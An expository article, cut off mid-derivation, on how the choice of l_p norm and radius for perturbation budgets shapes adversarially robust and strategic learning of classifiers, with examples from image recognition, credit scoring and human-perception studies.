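# Perturbation budgets in l1, l2, l-infinity and sub-unit quasi-norms, and what they do to the learnability of classifiers

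## Classifiers, manipulated inputs and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing something, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, and returns a category. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from examples whose categories are already known, assuming that later inputs will come from the same source. This assumption fails when someone with a stake in the answer can alter the input first. A perturbation budget limits such alterations by specifying how far an input may move and how to measure the distance. Most budgets measure it with an l_p norm, where the number p determines the type of distance, and p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. The choice of p strongly affects some mathematical results about learning under manipulation and has no effect on others.

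### Adversaries and strategic users

In a well-known case from image recognition, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They moved each value up or down, whichever would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The change was too small to see, but GoogLeNet classified the photograph differently. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

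Here, an adversary manipulates the inputs to make the classifier wrong, whatever the right answer is. The adversary acts only after the classifier has been trained. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training.

A loan applicant has a different aim. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to predict who will repay. Applicants want approval whether or not they are good risks, and they can adjust their applications to suit the rule, as Levanon and Rosenfeld point out in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021). One real adjustment, in the United States, is to become an authorized user on a relative's credit card. Avery, Brevoort and Canner, in a Federal Reserve study, noted that joining an old account with a good payment history may raise a person's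 credit score. Money (2026) reported on a study in which researchers from Rice and Wisconsin-Madison went through 16 years of credit records. They put the gain for young adults at 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. These borrowers were 2.9 percentage points likelier to get a mortgage. They were also more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on their payments than people who started from the same score without help. So the feature improved, and the thing the lender wanted to predict did not improve with it. (Parents often add children who are too young to borrow, so not every case is a deliberate attempt to please a scoring rule. The lender has the same problem either way.)

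A strategic user manipulates an input to get a positive decision, whatever the true label. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the model that most later work adopts. In its opening example, a school finds that the number of books in a household predicts a pupil's success well and uses it for admissions, so parents fill the attic with unread books. The user and the system can both gain, as when a good student gets into a good college, so Hardt and colleagues set aside the zero-sum games of earlier work on adversarial learning, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

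The standard models assume that both kinds of manipulator know the classifier. Hardt and colleagues justify this by arguing that secrecy is a weak defence, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions. Something like this has happened in digital credit, where lenders in developing countries score people by how they use their phones and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, imitated such a product in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, offering money to participants whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Disclosing the decision rule reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a method that anticipated the manipulation.

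The models also assume that the true label stays fixed when the features change. This assumption fails for a student who studies for an entrance exam. The classical theory counts every response as manipulation, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) covers cases where the action that changes a feature also improves the outcome.

### The size of a change

Write a change to an input as a list δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), with one entry for each of the d coordinates. For any p above 0, its l_p size is

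$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(|\delta_1|^p + \cdots + |\delta_d|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 1 the formula adds up the absolute changes, and at p = 2 it gives the straight-line length. As p grows, the largest absolute entry increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the l-infinity size equals that entry. The change (0.3, −0.4) has size 1.39 (rounded) at p = 1/2, 0.7 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity. The size of a given change never rises as p rises, so at a fixed radius a budget with a larger p allows every change that a budget with a smaller p allows, and usually more.

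A perturbation budget consists of an exponent p and a radius r. It allows every point whose difference from the input x has l_p size at most r, and these points form the l_p ball around x. The altered photograph lay within an l-infinity budget of radius 0.007. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe the l-infinity ball as a standard choice for images, because it lets every pixel value change by up to r.

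A Hamming budget, also written l0, limits how many coordinates may change but not by how much. The perturbations (0.3, −0.4) and (300, −400) both have size 2 because each changes two coordinates. An attacker with a small Hamming budget can repaint a few pixels of an image in any colour.

For p of at least 1, the l_p size is a norm, so the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality). Below 1 this inequality fails. At p = 1/2, for example, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size (1 + 0)² = 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4, where the triangle inequality would allow at most 2. For p below 1, the l_p size is therefore only a quasi-norm, meaning that it obeys a weaker inequality in which the sum of the sizes is multiplied by a constant factor. For p = 1/2 the factor is 2, which this example reaches.

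The ball also changes shape, becoming a four-pointed star with its tips on the axes. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), whose size at p = 1/2 is 2. The ball of radius 1 around the origin therefore contains both points but not their midpoint, so it is not convex, and any proof that relies on convexity no longer applies.

Leaving off the outer power 1/p restores the triangle inequality. The plain sum |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p is a true distance for every p from 0 to 1 (in the example the three values are 1, 1 and 2), though it no longer doubles when the change doubles. Levine and Feizi (2022) build their method on this distance in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*. The budget is unchanged, since the l_p ball of radius r is the same set of points as the ball of radius r^p in the new distance. Levine and Feizi acknowledged that attacks with p below 1 had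 yet to emerge in practice. They argue for studying them partly as a precaution and partly because such a budget acts as a softened Hamming budget. Small p favours changes to few coordinates, but an attacker who has rewritten some pixels can still adjust others slightly without using as much of the budget as a full change would.

### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

Learning theory mostly studies classifiers that label each input positive or negative. It starts from a hypothesis class, a fixed set of candidate classifiers such as all neural networks with a given architecture. Halfspaces are a much simpler class. In the plane, a halfspace classifier labels everything on one side of a straight line positive. The learner receives labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and looks for a classifier that will make few errors on new examples from the same distribution.

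How many examples this takes depends on how rich the class is. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3. A straight line can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on one line, because it can separate any one point from the other two or leave all three on the same side. No set of four points can be labelled in every way. By Radon's theorem, any four points in the plane can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes around them) overlap, so no line can put the two groups on opposite sides. If the points are the corners of a square, the groups are the two pairs of opposite corners, and the diagonals joining each pair cross. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of halfspaces is d + 1.

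Without manipulation, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classical result. Intuitively, a class that can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets can match any training data, so a good match is no evidence about inputs the learner has not seen.

### Robust error

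Once there is an adversary, a classifier can be right about x and still fail, because the input it actually receives is some other point in the ball. The robust error of a classifier h counts such failures. It is the probability, over a fresh labelled example (x, y), that some allowed change makes the prediction differ from the given label:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_p \le r \text{ and } h(z) \ne y\right].$$

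If h labels x correctly, the margin of x is its l_p distance to the decision boundary. If the margin is larger than r, no change within the budget alters the prediction. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction is robust in this sense.

The obvious way to learn against an adversary is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat RERM as the formal counterpart of adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on inputs altered to fool it. RERM is a proper learner, since it always outputs a member of the class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members. In ordinary learning theory, restricting oneself to proper learners requires few extra examples. When inputs can be manipulated, however, there are classes and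 perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails and an improper one succeeds.

Results also differ in what they assume about the data. The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and compares the learner's robust error with that of the best classifier in the class.

### The induced class

In Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic users, the perturbation budget depends on the value of acceptance. A rejected user scores −1 and an accepted user scores +1, so acceptance is worth 2. A user who would otherwise be rejected moves if and only if the cost of reaching some accepted point is less than 2. If cost is proportional to the l_p size of the move, the points with cost below 2 form an open l_p ball around the user's starting point. Filmus and colleagues drop the costs and begin with the set of points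 within reach of x. In their model, x is finally positive if some point in that set is positive.

Applying that rule to a classifier h gives a new function from original inputs to final decisions, and applying it to every member of the hypothesis class gives the induced class. The learner publishes a classifier from the original class, but the corresponding function in the induced class determines the final decisions, so the relevant VC dimension is that of the induced class. When every input has a ball of the same radius r around it, the positive region expands by r in all directions, as measured in l_p, and the negative region shrinks accordingly.

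Under an adversary, an example counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gives its true label everywhere in the ball around it. Cullina and colleagues handle this by adding a third output, "always wrong", for each x whose ball contains both answers. Both regions then lose a strip along the boundary, so the effect is not the swelling described above. Filmus and colleagues connect the two settings by noting that an adversary behaves like a population of users who each want the opposite of their true label.

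The gap between the strategic and adversarial settings can be large even in one dimension, where every l_p size is the absolute value and the choice of p makes no difference. Suppose the input 0 has probability 70% and a negative label, and the input 1 has probability 30% and a positive label. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds, which classify every input from some number t upward as positive, and r is 0.6. In the strategic setting, a user at 0 can reach 0.6 and a user at 1 can reach 1.6. A threshold at 1.2 makes no errors, although users at 1 have to move 0.2 to be classified as positive. In the adversarial setting, an adversary can move either input to 0.5, where any classifier is wrong for one of them. The lowest possible robust error is therefore 0.3, which comes from misclassifying the rarer input, and a richer hypothesis class would not reduce it.

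Thresholds are nevertheless learnable against this adversary. A class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for every tolerance ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the data distribution, for a learner to come within ε of the lowest robust error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. For strategic users, the definition replaces robust error with the error of the final decisions. The learner is compared only with the best classifier in the class, which may itself be bad. In the example, a learner with enough data settles on a threshold above 0.6 and fails on all the positive examples, but it still satisfies the definition. Cullina and colleagues distinguish the adversary's effect on the best robust error in the class, which a stronger adversary can never lower, from its effect on the number of examples needed to get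 close to that error. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that the worst-case number need not grow by more than a constant factor. A proof that a class is learnable under some budget therefore doesn't show that the class contains a classifier worth deploying, which depends on the data and on how r compares with the distance between positive and negative inputs.

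## Choosing a norm and a radius

Many robustness experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, because each pixel has three colour values. The norm determines how an attacker can spread a change across these coordinates. An l-infinity budget of r lets every coordinate move by up to r at once, and leaving some unchanged doesn't let the others move further. Under an l2 budget, a large move in one coordinate leaves less for the rest. An l1 budget limits only the total absolute change, however the attacker spreads it. With p below 1, the budget allows the largest total change when the attacker concentrates it in a few coordinates.

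### A few large changes or many small ones

A short calculation explains the difference. If k coordinates each change by t, the sum inside the definition of the l_p size is kt^p, and the size is

$$\left(k\,t^p\right)^{1/p} = k^{1/p}\,t.$$

Under an lp budget of radius r, an attacker can change k coordinates by r/k^(1/p) each. With a radius of 8, the attacker can move a single coordinate by 8 or spread the change equally over four. Each of the four can then move by 8 in l-infinity, 4 in l2, 2 in l1 and 1/2 at p = 1/2, for a total absolute change of 32, 16, 8 or 2. Spreading the change increases the total when p is above 1, leaves it the same at p = 1, and reduces it when p is below 1.

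An l_p budget of radius r caps the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinate changes at r^p, so changing one coordinate by t uses t^p of the cap. For p below 1, t^p is concave, so each further unit of change in a coordinate uses less of the cap than the last. At p = 1/2, a change of 1 uses 1, a change of 4 uses 2 and a change of 9 uses 3. Moving four coordinates by 1 each therefore uses 4, twice as much as moving one coordinate by 4. For p above 1, t^p is convex, so each further unit uses more than the last. At p = 2, moving one coordinate by 4 uses 16, while moving four coordinates by 1 each uses 4.

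These examples use equal changes, but a general inequality covers every change in the ball. Take any δ, set aside its k largest entries (in absolute value), and measure the rest in l2. For p up to 2, a bound that Vybíral (2010) reviews in *Average best m-term approximation* becomes

$$\|\text{rest}\|_2 \le (k+1)^{1/2-1/p}\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

To prove this, let S be the l_p size of δ and a the magnitude of its (k+1)th largest entry. At least k + 1 entries have magnitude at least a, so (k+1)a^p is at most S^p, and a is at most (k+1)^(−1/p) S. Each entry outside the k largest has magnitude b at most a, so b^2 is at most a^(2−p) b^p, and these squares sum to at most a^(2−p) S^p. Substituting the bound on a and taking the square root gives the result.

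Replacing k + 1 by k weakens the bound slightly and makes it easier to use. For k = 10, everything outside the ten largest entries has an l2 size of at most 0.032 times the budget at p = 1/2 and 0.32 times the budget at p = 1. At p = 2 the factor is 1, so the inequality gives nothing. There is little room to improve it for small p, since Vybíral notes that some vectors come within a factor of 2^(1/p) of the bound, which is 4 at p = 1/2. (Many papers call the inequality Stechkin's lemma. According to *Hyperbolic Cross Approximation* (2016), Stechkin never stated it, even in a special case.)

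Most of a small-p ball consists of changes that are tiny in every entry, rather than sparse changes, which have few nonzero entries. Vybíral showed that a typical random point on the surface looks like noise. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the point's entries cluster around d^(−1/p), which is about one ten-millionth for a CIFAR-10 image at p = 1/2. The large changes are all in the tips of the star-shaped ball, which take up very little of its volume. An attacker will look for those large changes, so sampling random points from the ball would be a poor test of a classifier.

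Under an l1 budget, an attacker can concentrate the change in a few coordinates or spread it over many. Attacks on image classifiers tend to concentrate it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether they need to by capping how far any single coordinate could move. With coordinates scaled from 0 to 1, their l1 radius for CIFAR-10 was 4, enough to move four coordinates across the full range. With a cap of 32/255, an attacker has to change at least 32 coordinates to use the whole radius. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps no higher than 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median peak change fell by 80%.

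The attack algorithm has to apply the cap throughout its search. Trimming a finished perturbation to fit gives the algorithm no chance to move the lost change to other features, and it lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. Results also varied more for adversarially trained networks, so Shirian and colleagues rule out a universal cap. An l1 budget thus allows a perturbation to be concentrated in a few features but does not require it. If the real manipulator cannot make large changes to single features, an l1 radius alone describes the threat poorly, and the budget should also include a cap.

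### What happens as p goes to zero

A budget with very small p resembles a Hamming budget. Whether it turns into one depends on what stays fixed as p shrinks.

Suppose the cap on the sum |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p stays fixed as p tends to 0. Each changed coordinate's term tends to 1 and each unchanged coordinate's term is 0, so the sum tends to the number of changed coordinates. If no coordinate can change by more than 1, as with pixel values between 0 and 1, a cap of 10 allows any change to ten coordinates at every p. Any given change to more than ten coordinates exceeds the cap once p is small enough, so the limit is a Hamming budget of 10.

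If we fix the quasi-norm radius r instead, the corresponding cap on the sum is r^p, which tends to 1 as p approaches 0, whatever r is. Changing two coordinates by t each gives a quasi-norm of 2^(1/p) t, which is 4t at p = 1/2 and 1,024t at p = 1/10. As p shrinks, every change to two or more coordinates eventually leaves the ball, and in the limit only one coordinate may move, by up to r. To keep room for ten changes of size 1, the radius would have to grow as 10^(1/p), reaching 100 at p = 1/2 and ten billion at p = 1/10. For very small p, it is much more sensible to state the budget as a cap on the sum, as Levine and Feizi do.

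For binary features, choosing a finite p only relabels the radius. Each coordinate changes by 0 or 1, so |δ_i|^p is the same for every p, and the sum is always the Hamming count. An l_p ball of radius 3 allows one flipped bit at p = 1/2, three at p = 1 and nine at p = 2, which are Hamming budgets of 1, 3 and 9. The l-infinity budget is useless here, since a radius below 1 allows no change and a radius of 1 allows every input.

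### Converting a budget from one norm to another

For two exponents p < q and d coordinates, the sizes of any change satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_q \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|\delta\|_q,$$

where 1/q counts as 0 if q is infinite. The two sizes are equal when only one coordinate changes, and they are furthest apart when all d coordinates change by the same amount. The first inequality is the nesting of balls at a fixed radius. By the second, the l_q ball of radius r lies inside the l_p ball of radius d^(1/p−1/q) r.

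The last factor can be very large. A standard l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an 8-bit image. The table gives the size of the largest change this budget allows, which moves all 3,072 values by eight steps. It also gives how many values an attacker could move by one step if the radius were 8/255 in each of the other norms.

| Exponent | Size of the full 8/255 change | Values that can move one step at radius 8/255 |
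|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | about 296,000 | 2 |
| l1 | 96.4 | 8 |
| l2 | 1.74 | 64 |
| l-infinity | 0.031 | all 3,072 (by up to eight steps each) |

Equal radii in different norms are therefore nowhere near equally strict. Comparing a classifier's robust error in l1 and l-infinity at the same radius mostly compares the sizes of the two balls. (The damage also depends on the classifier. For a linear score, the dual norm of its weights determines how far a budget can push it.)

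No choice of radius makes the balls coincide. An l2 ball needs radius 1.74 to contain the whole l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and that radius also lets an attacker move three colour values from one end of the scale to the other, a change with l2 norm √3, or about 1.73. An l1 ball needs radius 96.4 to contain the same l-infinity ball, which lets an attacker rewrite 32 whole pixels, about 3% of the picture. The largest l2 ball that fits inside the l-infinity ball has radius 8/255 and excludes nearly all the perturbations that make the l-infinity budget dangerous.

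The same inequalities convert guarantees. For p < q, a proof that no change in an l_q ball alters a prediction also covers the smaller l_p ball of the same radius. Converting an l_p guarantee to l_q divides the radius by d^(1/p−1/q). For example, an l2 guarantee of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers l-infinity changes of only about 0.009, a little over two steps of 1/255. An l1 guarantee always yields one for p = 1/2, but Levine and Feizi obtained better guarantees by designing the classifier for the smaller exponent.

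### From the manipulator to the budget

The choice among these balls should start with who will change the inputs and what limits the change. For a strategic user, the limit is economic. When cost is proportional to the l_p size of the change, r is the value of acceptance divided by the cost per unit of change. An applicant who values a loan at $600 and pays $200 per unit of change has a radius of 3. Applicants with more money or more to gain have larger radii, and Filmus and colleagues allow the reachable set to vary with the starting point.

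An adversary is usually limited by detection or by access. Most work on images assumes, as Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) spell out in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, that an inspector looks at each item before it reaches the classifier and removes anything suspicious. When the inspector is a person, r should reflect the largest change that this person will overlook. An unattended malware scanner has no such inspector, so visibility doesn't matter, and the constraint is how much of a file the attacker can rewrite without breaking it.

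The next thing to establish is how the cost of changing one feature grows with the size of the change:

- Someone who has broken into a database can overwrite an entry completely almost as easily as adjust it slightly. This cost is concave and suits a p below 1 or a Hamming budget.
- A borrower who pays down debt to look safer pays dollar for dollar, which suits l1.
- A borrower who inflates a phone log can add a few calls a day without trouble, but adding hundreds takes up the whole day. This cost is convex and suits a p above 1.

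Some features can also be harder to change than others. An l_p ball weights all coordinates equally, so a one-year change in account history counts the same as a one-dollar change in income unless someone rescales them. The simplest remedy is to rescale each feature so that a one-unit change is equally hard for the manipulator to make. Levine and Feizi's method is more flexible because it works for any sum of increasing concave functions of the changes to individual features, and the function can differ from one feature to another.

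It also matters whether costs add up across features. With a finite p, all the changes come out of one purse, so money spent on one feature is not available for another. An l-infinity budget gives each feature its own separate allowance, which fits a set of sensors that can each be off by a fixed tolerance. If the manipulator's abilities are observable, there is a rough way to estimate p. Find how far the manipulator can move one feature alone, and then how far each of four features can move when all four change together. The formula for equal changes puts the ratio at 4^(−1/p):

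| Reach in each of four features, as a share of the reach in one | Implied exponent |
|---|---|
| the same | l-infinity |
| 1/2 | p = 2 |
| 1/4 | p = 1 |
| 1/16 | p = 1/2 |

If the answer depends heavily on which four features they are, even after rescaling, no l_p budget fits. This is likely when one action changes several features together, as joining a relative's credit card account does. A manipulation graph, which lists the inputs reachable from each starting point, may then be a better description. Filmus and colleagues mention such graphs among the cost structures studied in earlier work. Their own results also cover distances between probability distributions.

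When r bounds an adversary, it must also be small enough that the original label remains correct. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is already too large for some images. Their best network classified 74% of attacked images correctly, and they predicted from the performance of networks of many sizes that further scaling would level off near 90%. From a small study with human participants, they estimated that people also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The radius is too large for those images because the test marks a classifier wrong for naming what the image now looks like.

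Invisibility is a stricter requirement. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original face photographs with altered ones and performed at chance level when the l-infinity radius was 4/255. At 8/255 the change is borderline visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) scored changes of this size with LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network's features to approximate human judgement. The average was 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it, and 0.006 for saving it as a near-lossless JPEG. In a minority of cases the change was visible on close inspection. A faint texture reveals the attack only if someone is looking for tampering, so which threshold matters depends on the inspector's job.

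An evaluation need not commit to a single radius when the right one is unclear. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) recommends plotting the error against the radius, so that readers can look up the r that fits their application.

### How well l_p size matches human perception

The procedure works best when the manipulator's costs follow some l_p formula. Image research has mostly used l_p size as a stand-in for visibility, often without checking that the two match. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used l_p sizes of pixel changes. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that l_p size matches perception well.

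Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small l_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In their two examples, slightly shifting or rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph left the dog or horse recognizable but changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, with an l2 distance of at least 15.83 and an l-infinity distance of at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Any reasonable l_p budget excludes such changes, although they fool networks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to withstand l-infinity attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations, and that other attacks use stickers or fake eyeglasses, which are hard to describe mathematically.

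Images can also be close and look different. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small images, with separate groups seeing unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, and images altered to fool people as well. For the Hamming budget they used handwritten digits, 75 of which a team member edited by hand. For l2 and l-infinity they used CIFAR-10 photographs and steered an attack algorithm towards or away from structural similarity (SSIM), a formula for perceived image quality. The table gives the share of correct labels.

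| Budget | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, radius 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, radius 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is the most striking. A few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another, and a Hamming budget does not limit how dark those strokes can be. The results for photographs depend more on the radii, both of which are over three times the CIFAR-10 values discussed above (0.1 against 0.031, and 6 against 1.74). Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but might also rule out some attacks that fool only networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' later result suggests that the problem is smaller at 8/255 but still present.

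Sen and colleagues found a way to test, for every p at once, whether perception follows an l_p size. If two alterations each change s values by the same amount a, both have size a·s^(1/p), whatever p is. So if perception followed any l_p size, people would notice both at the same a. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they could just notice it. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks.

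Changes of the same l_p size were not equally noticeable. On the cat picture, people noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median of 62 levels (out of 255), but at 37 levels when the 288 red values were around the eyes. Colour also mattered. On the panda picture, people noticed a change to all three colours of 96 pixels at 31 levels, but a change to only the red values of 288 pixels, which alters the same number of values, took 57.5 levels. Changing every value in the panda picture took a median of 9.5 levels to notice, while changing only a central square took 6, perhaps because the square had a visible edge. No l_p size can account for that result, because the change to the whole picture is larger for every p. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues compared, p = 3 fitted best, though still poorly, and none of the standard budgets uses it.

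These participants could flip back to the original, which a real inspector usually cannot do, and they saw only three photographs. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about the right threshold. These limitations hardly affect the main result, because a single pair of equal-sized alterations with different thresholds is enough to rule out every p.

More recent measurements support this. In *VeilLens* (2026), two methods altered street photographs within the same l-infinity radius of 8/255, but one produced 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other. That method changed 99.3% of the pixels, while the other changed 61.3%. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so it does not capture this difference.

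A better measure is harder to find. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected people's ratings of altered images and concluded that formulas for image fidelity are a solid alternative to l_p norms. Other experiments were less encouraging. Neither SSIM nor the distance between a neural network's internal features fit Sen and colleagues' data. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 out of 1 between two portraits that differed by a face swap, but only 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and its slightly shifted or rotated copy. They had found the same two failures in l_p norms.

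*Adversarial Robustness Curves* concedes that no norm can represent human perception, because whether people notice a change depends on the image. It still defends l_p robustness as a reasonable lower bound, since changes with a small l_p size are often imperceptible. If every change in an l_p ball of radius r is invisible, a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against an attacker whose only constraint is visibility, but one that succeeds there may still fail on a rotated image. Robustness inside the ball is therefore a fair minimum requirement if r is small enough to keep the changes invisible, but the ball is a poor description of everything an attacker might do. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also argues that no single l_p norm can account for all of people's similarity judgements.

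None of this is evidence against using an l_p budget for a loan applicant, who is limited by money or effort. The evidence for that budget has to come from how much money or effort the changes take.

### Learning when the right budget is uncertain

The person training a classifier often knows roughly what kind of manipulation to expect but not the exact norm or radius. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) asked what a learner can still achieve given only a family of possible budgets that contains the true one.

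The easiest case is a known norm with an unknown radius. The possible balls are then nested, and Lechner and colleagues proved that in the realizable setting every class of finite VC dimension remains learnable. The learner looks for the largest budget in the family at which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the training examples. Some classifier in the class has zero robust error under the true budget, so the budget the learner finds is at least as large, and a classifier robust to it is also robust to the true one. The full method repeats this step on parts of the data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Their bound on the number of examples is the same as the one this technique gives for a known budget.

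This fails in the agnostic setting, as a small example shows. Suppose the possible inputs are the points 0, 1 and 2.5 on a line. The input 0 is positive and has probability 1/4, the input 2.5 is negative and has probability 3/4, and the input 1 occurs only as a result of manipulation. The class has two classifiers, which differ only in their label for 1. If the radius is 1, only the positive input can be moved to 1, so labelling 1 positive gives a robust error of 0 and labelling it negative gives 1/4. If the radius is 1.5, both inputs can be moved to 1, so labelling it positive gives a robust error of 3/4 and labelling it negative gives 1/4. Unmanipulated examples have the same distribution at both radii, so no number of them is enough to determine which classifier is better.

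Uncertainty about the norm is harder to deal with. For each of p = 0, 1, 2 and infinity, the balls of different radii form a nested family, but a ball from one family need not contain or lie inside a ball from another. Lechner and colleagues show that two nested families can be enough to make every learner fail in the realizable setting. In a version of their example, the input −3 is positive, the input 3 is negative, and a threshold classifier labels everything up to some point positive. Suppose manipulators on the left can move by up to 3.5 and those on the right by up to 1.75. The threshold then has to lie between 0.5 and 1.25. If the two distances are swapped, it has to lie between −1.25 and −0.5. No threshold works for both cases, and the learner cannot tell from the training examples which one holds.

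Two additions restore learnability. One is a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and an input, it either returns an allowed change that alters the prediction or confirms that none exists. With k nested families, the learner trains one classifier for each and uses the oracle to choose among them. This also works in the agnostic setting. But the oracle has to know the true budget and never miss an attack. A company that can hire its likely attackers might come close, but an ordinary attack algorithm may fail to find a change that exists.

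The other addition lets the classifier abstain on a manipulated input without penalty, though abstaining on an unmanipulated one still counts as an error. The learner again trains one classifier for each family and answers only where they all agree. These classifiers are all accurate on unmanipulated inputs, so they rarely disagree there. On a manipulated input, the classifier for the true family is usually right, and when it is, the combined classifier either answers correctly or abstains. This method needs no oracle, but the proof requires the realizable setting, and the bound on the number of examples grows roughly with the square of the number of families.

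For some classes, a learner that may abstain does not need a specified norm p or radius r. It keeps every classifier that fits the training data and answers only where they all agree. With thresholds, it answers "positive" up to the last positive example, "negative" from the first negative example onwards, and abstains in the gap. Lechner and colleagues proved that this method works, in the realizable setting, for any class with finite VC dimension and a finite disagreement coefficient, which limits the size of the region where nearly optimal classifiers can disagree. Realizability is a strong assumption for photographs, since even people do not reach zero robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It is more plausible for data with wide gaps between the categories.

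## What a linear classifier becomes under each norm

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input positive if the total reaches a cutoff. In symbols, it computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and answers "positive" when w·x is at least t. These are the halfspaces in d dimensions. For such a classifier, the effect of a perturbation budget comes down to one number, the most that any allowed change can add to the score. (The most it can subtract is the same, because every l_p ball is symmetric.)

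### How far a budget can move the score

A change δ moves the score by w·δ. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the radius is 1. Under an l-infinity budget, both features can rise by 1, so the score rises by 7. Under an l1 budget, each unit of change adds 3 in the first feature or 4 in the second, so the manipulator puts everything into the second and raises the score by 4. Under an l2 budget, the best change is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the direction of the weights and raises the score by 5.

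For any p of at least 1, the general formula is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le r} w\cdot\delta = r\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The l_q size of the weights is the dual norm. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an l-infinity budget, their Euclidean length for l2, and the largest absolute weight for l1. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p. For p above 1, a change reaches this limit if its entries have the same signs as the weights and magnitudes proportional to |w_i|^(q−1). For p = 1, the manipulator reaches it by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, in the direction of that weight's sign.

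*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves a version of the dual-norm result for strategic users who find some features harder to change than others. The dual norm then counts a weight more heavily if its feature is easier to change.

The l_p distance from x to the decision boundary is the gap between its score and the cutoff, divided by the dual norm of the weights: |w·x − t| / ‖w‖_q. In the example, an input that scores 10 points above the cutoff has a margin of 10/7 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 2.5 in l1.

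### Exponents below 1

For p below 1 the formula for q gives a negative number, so there is no dual norm to look up. A short derivation settles the matter. Any change δ satisfies

$$w\cdot\delta \;\le\; \max_i|w_i|\;\|\delta\|_1 \;\le\; \max_i|w_i|\;\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; r\max_i|w_i|,$$

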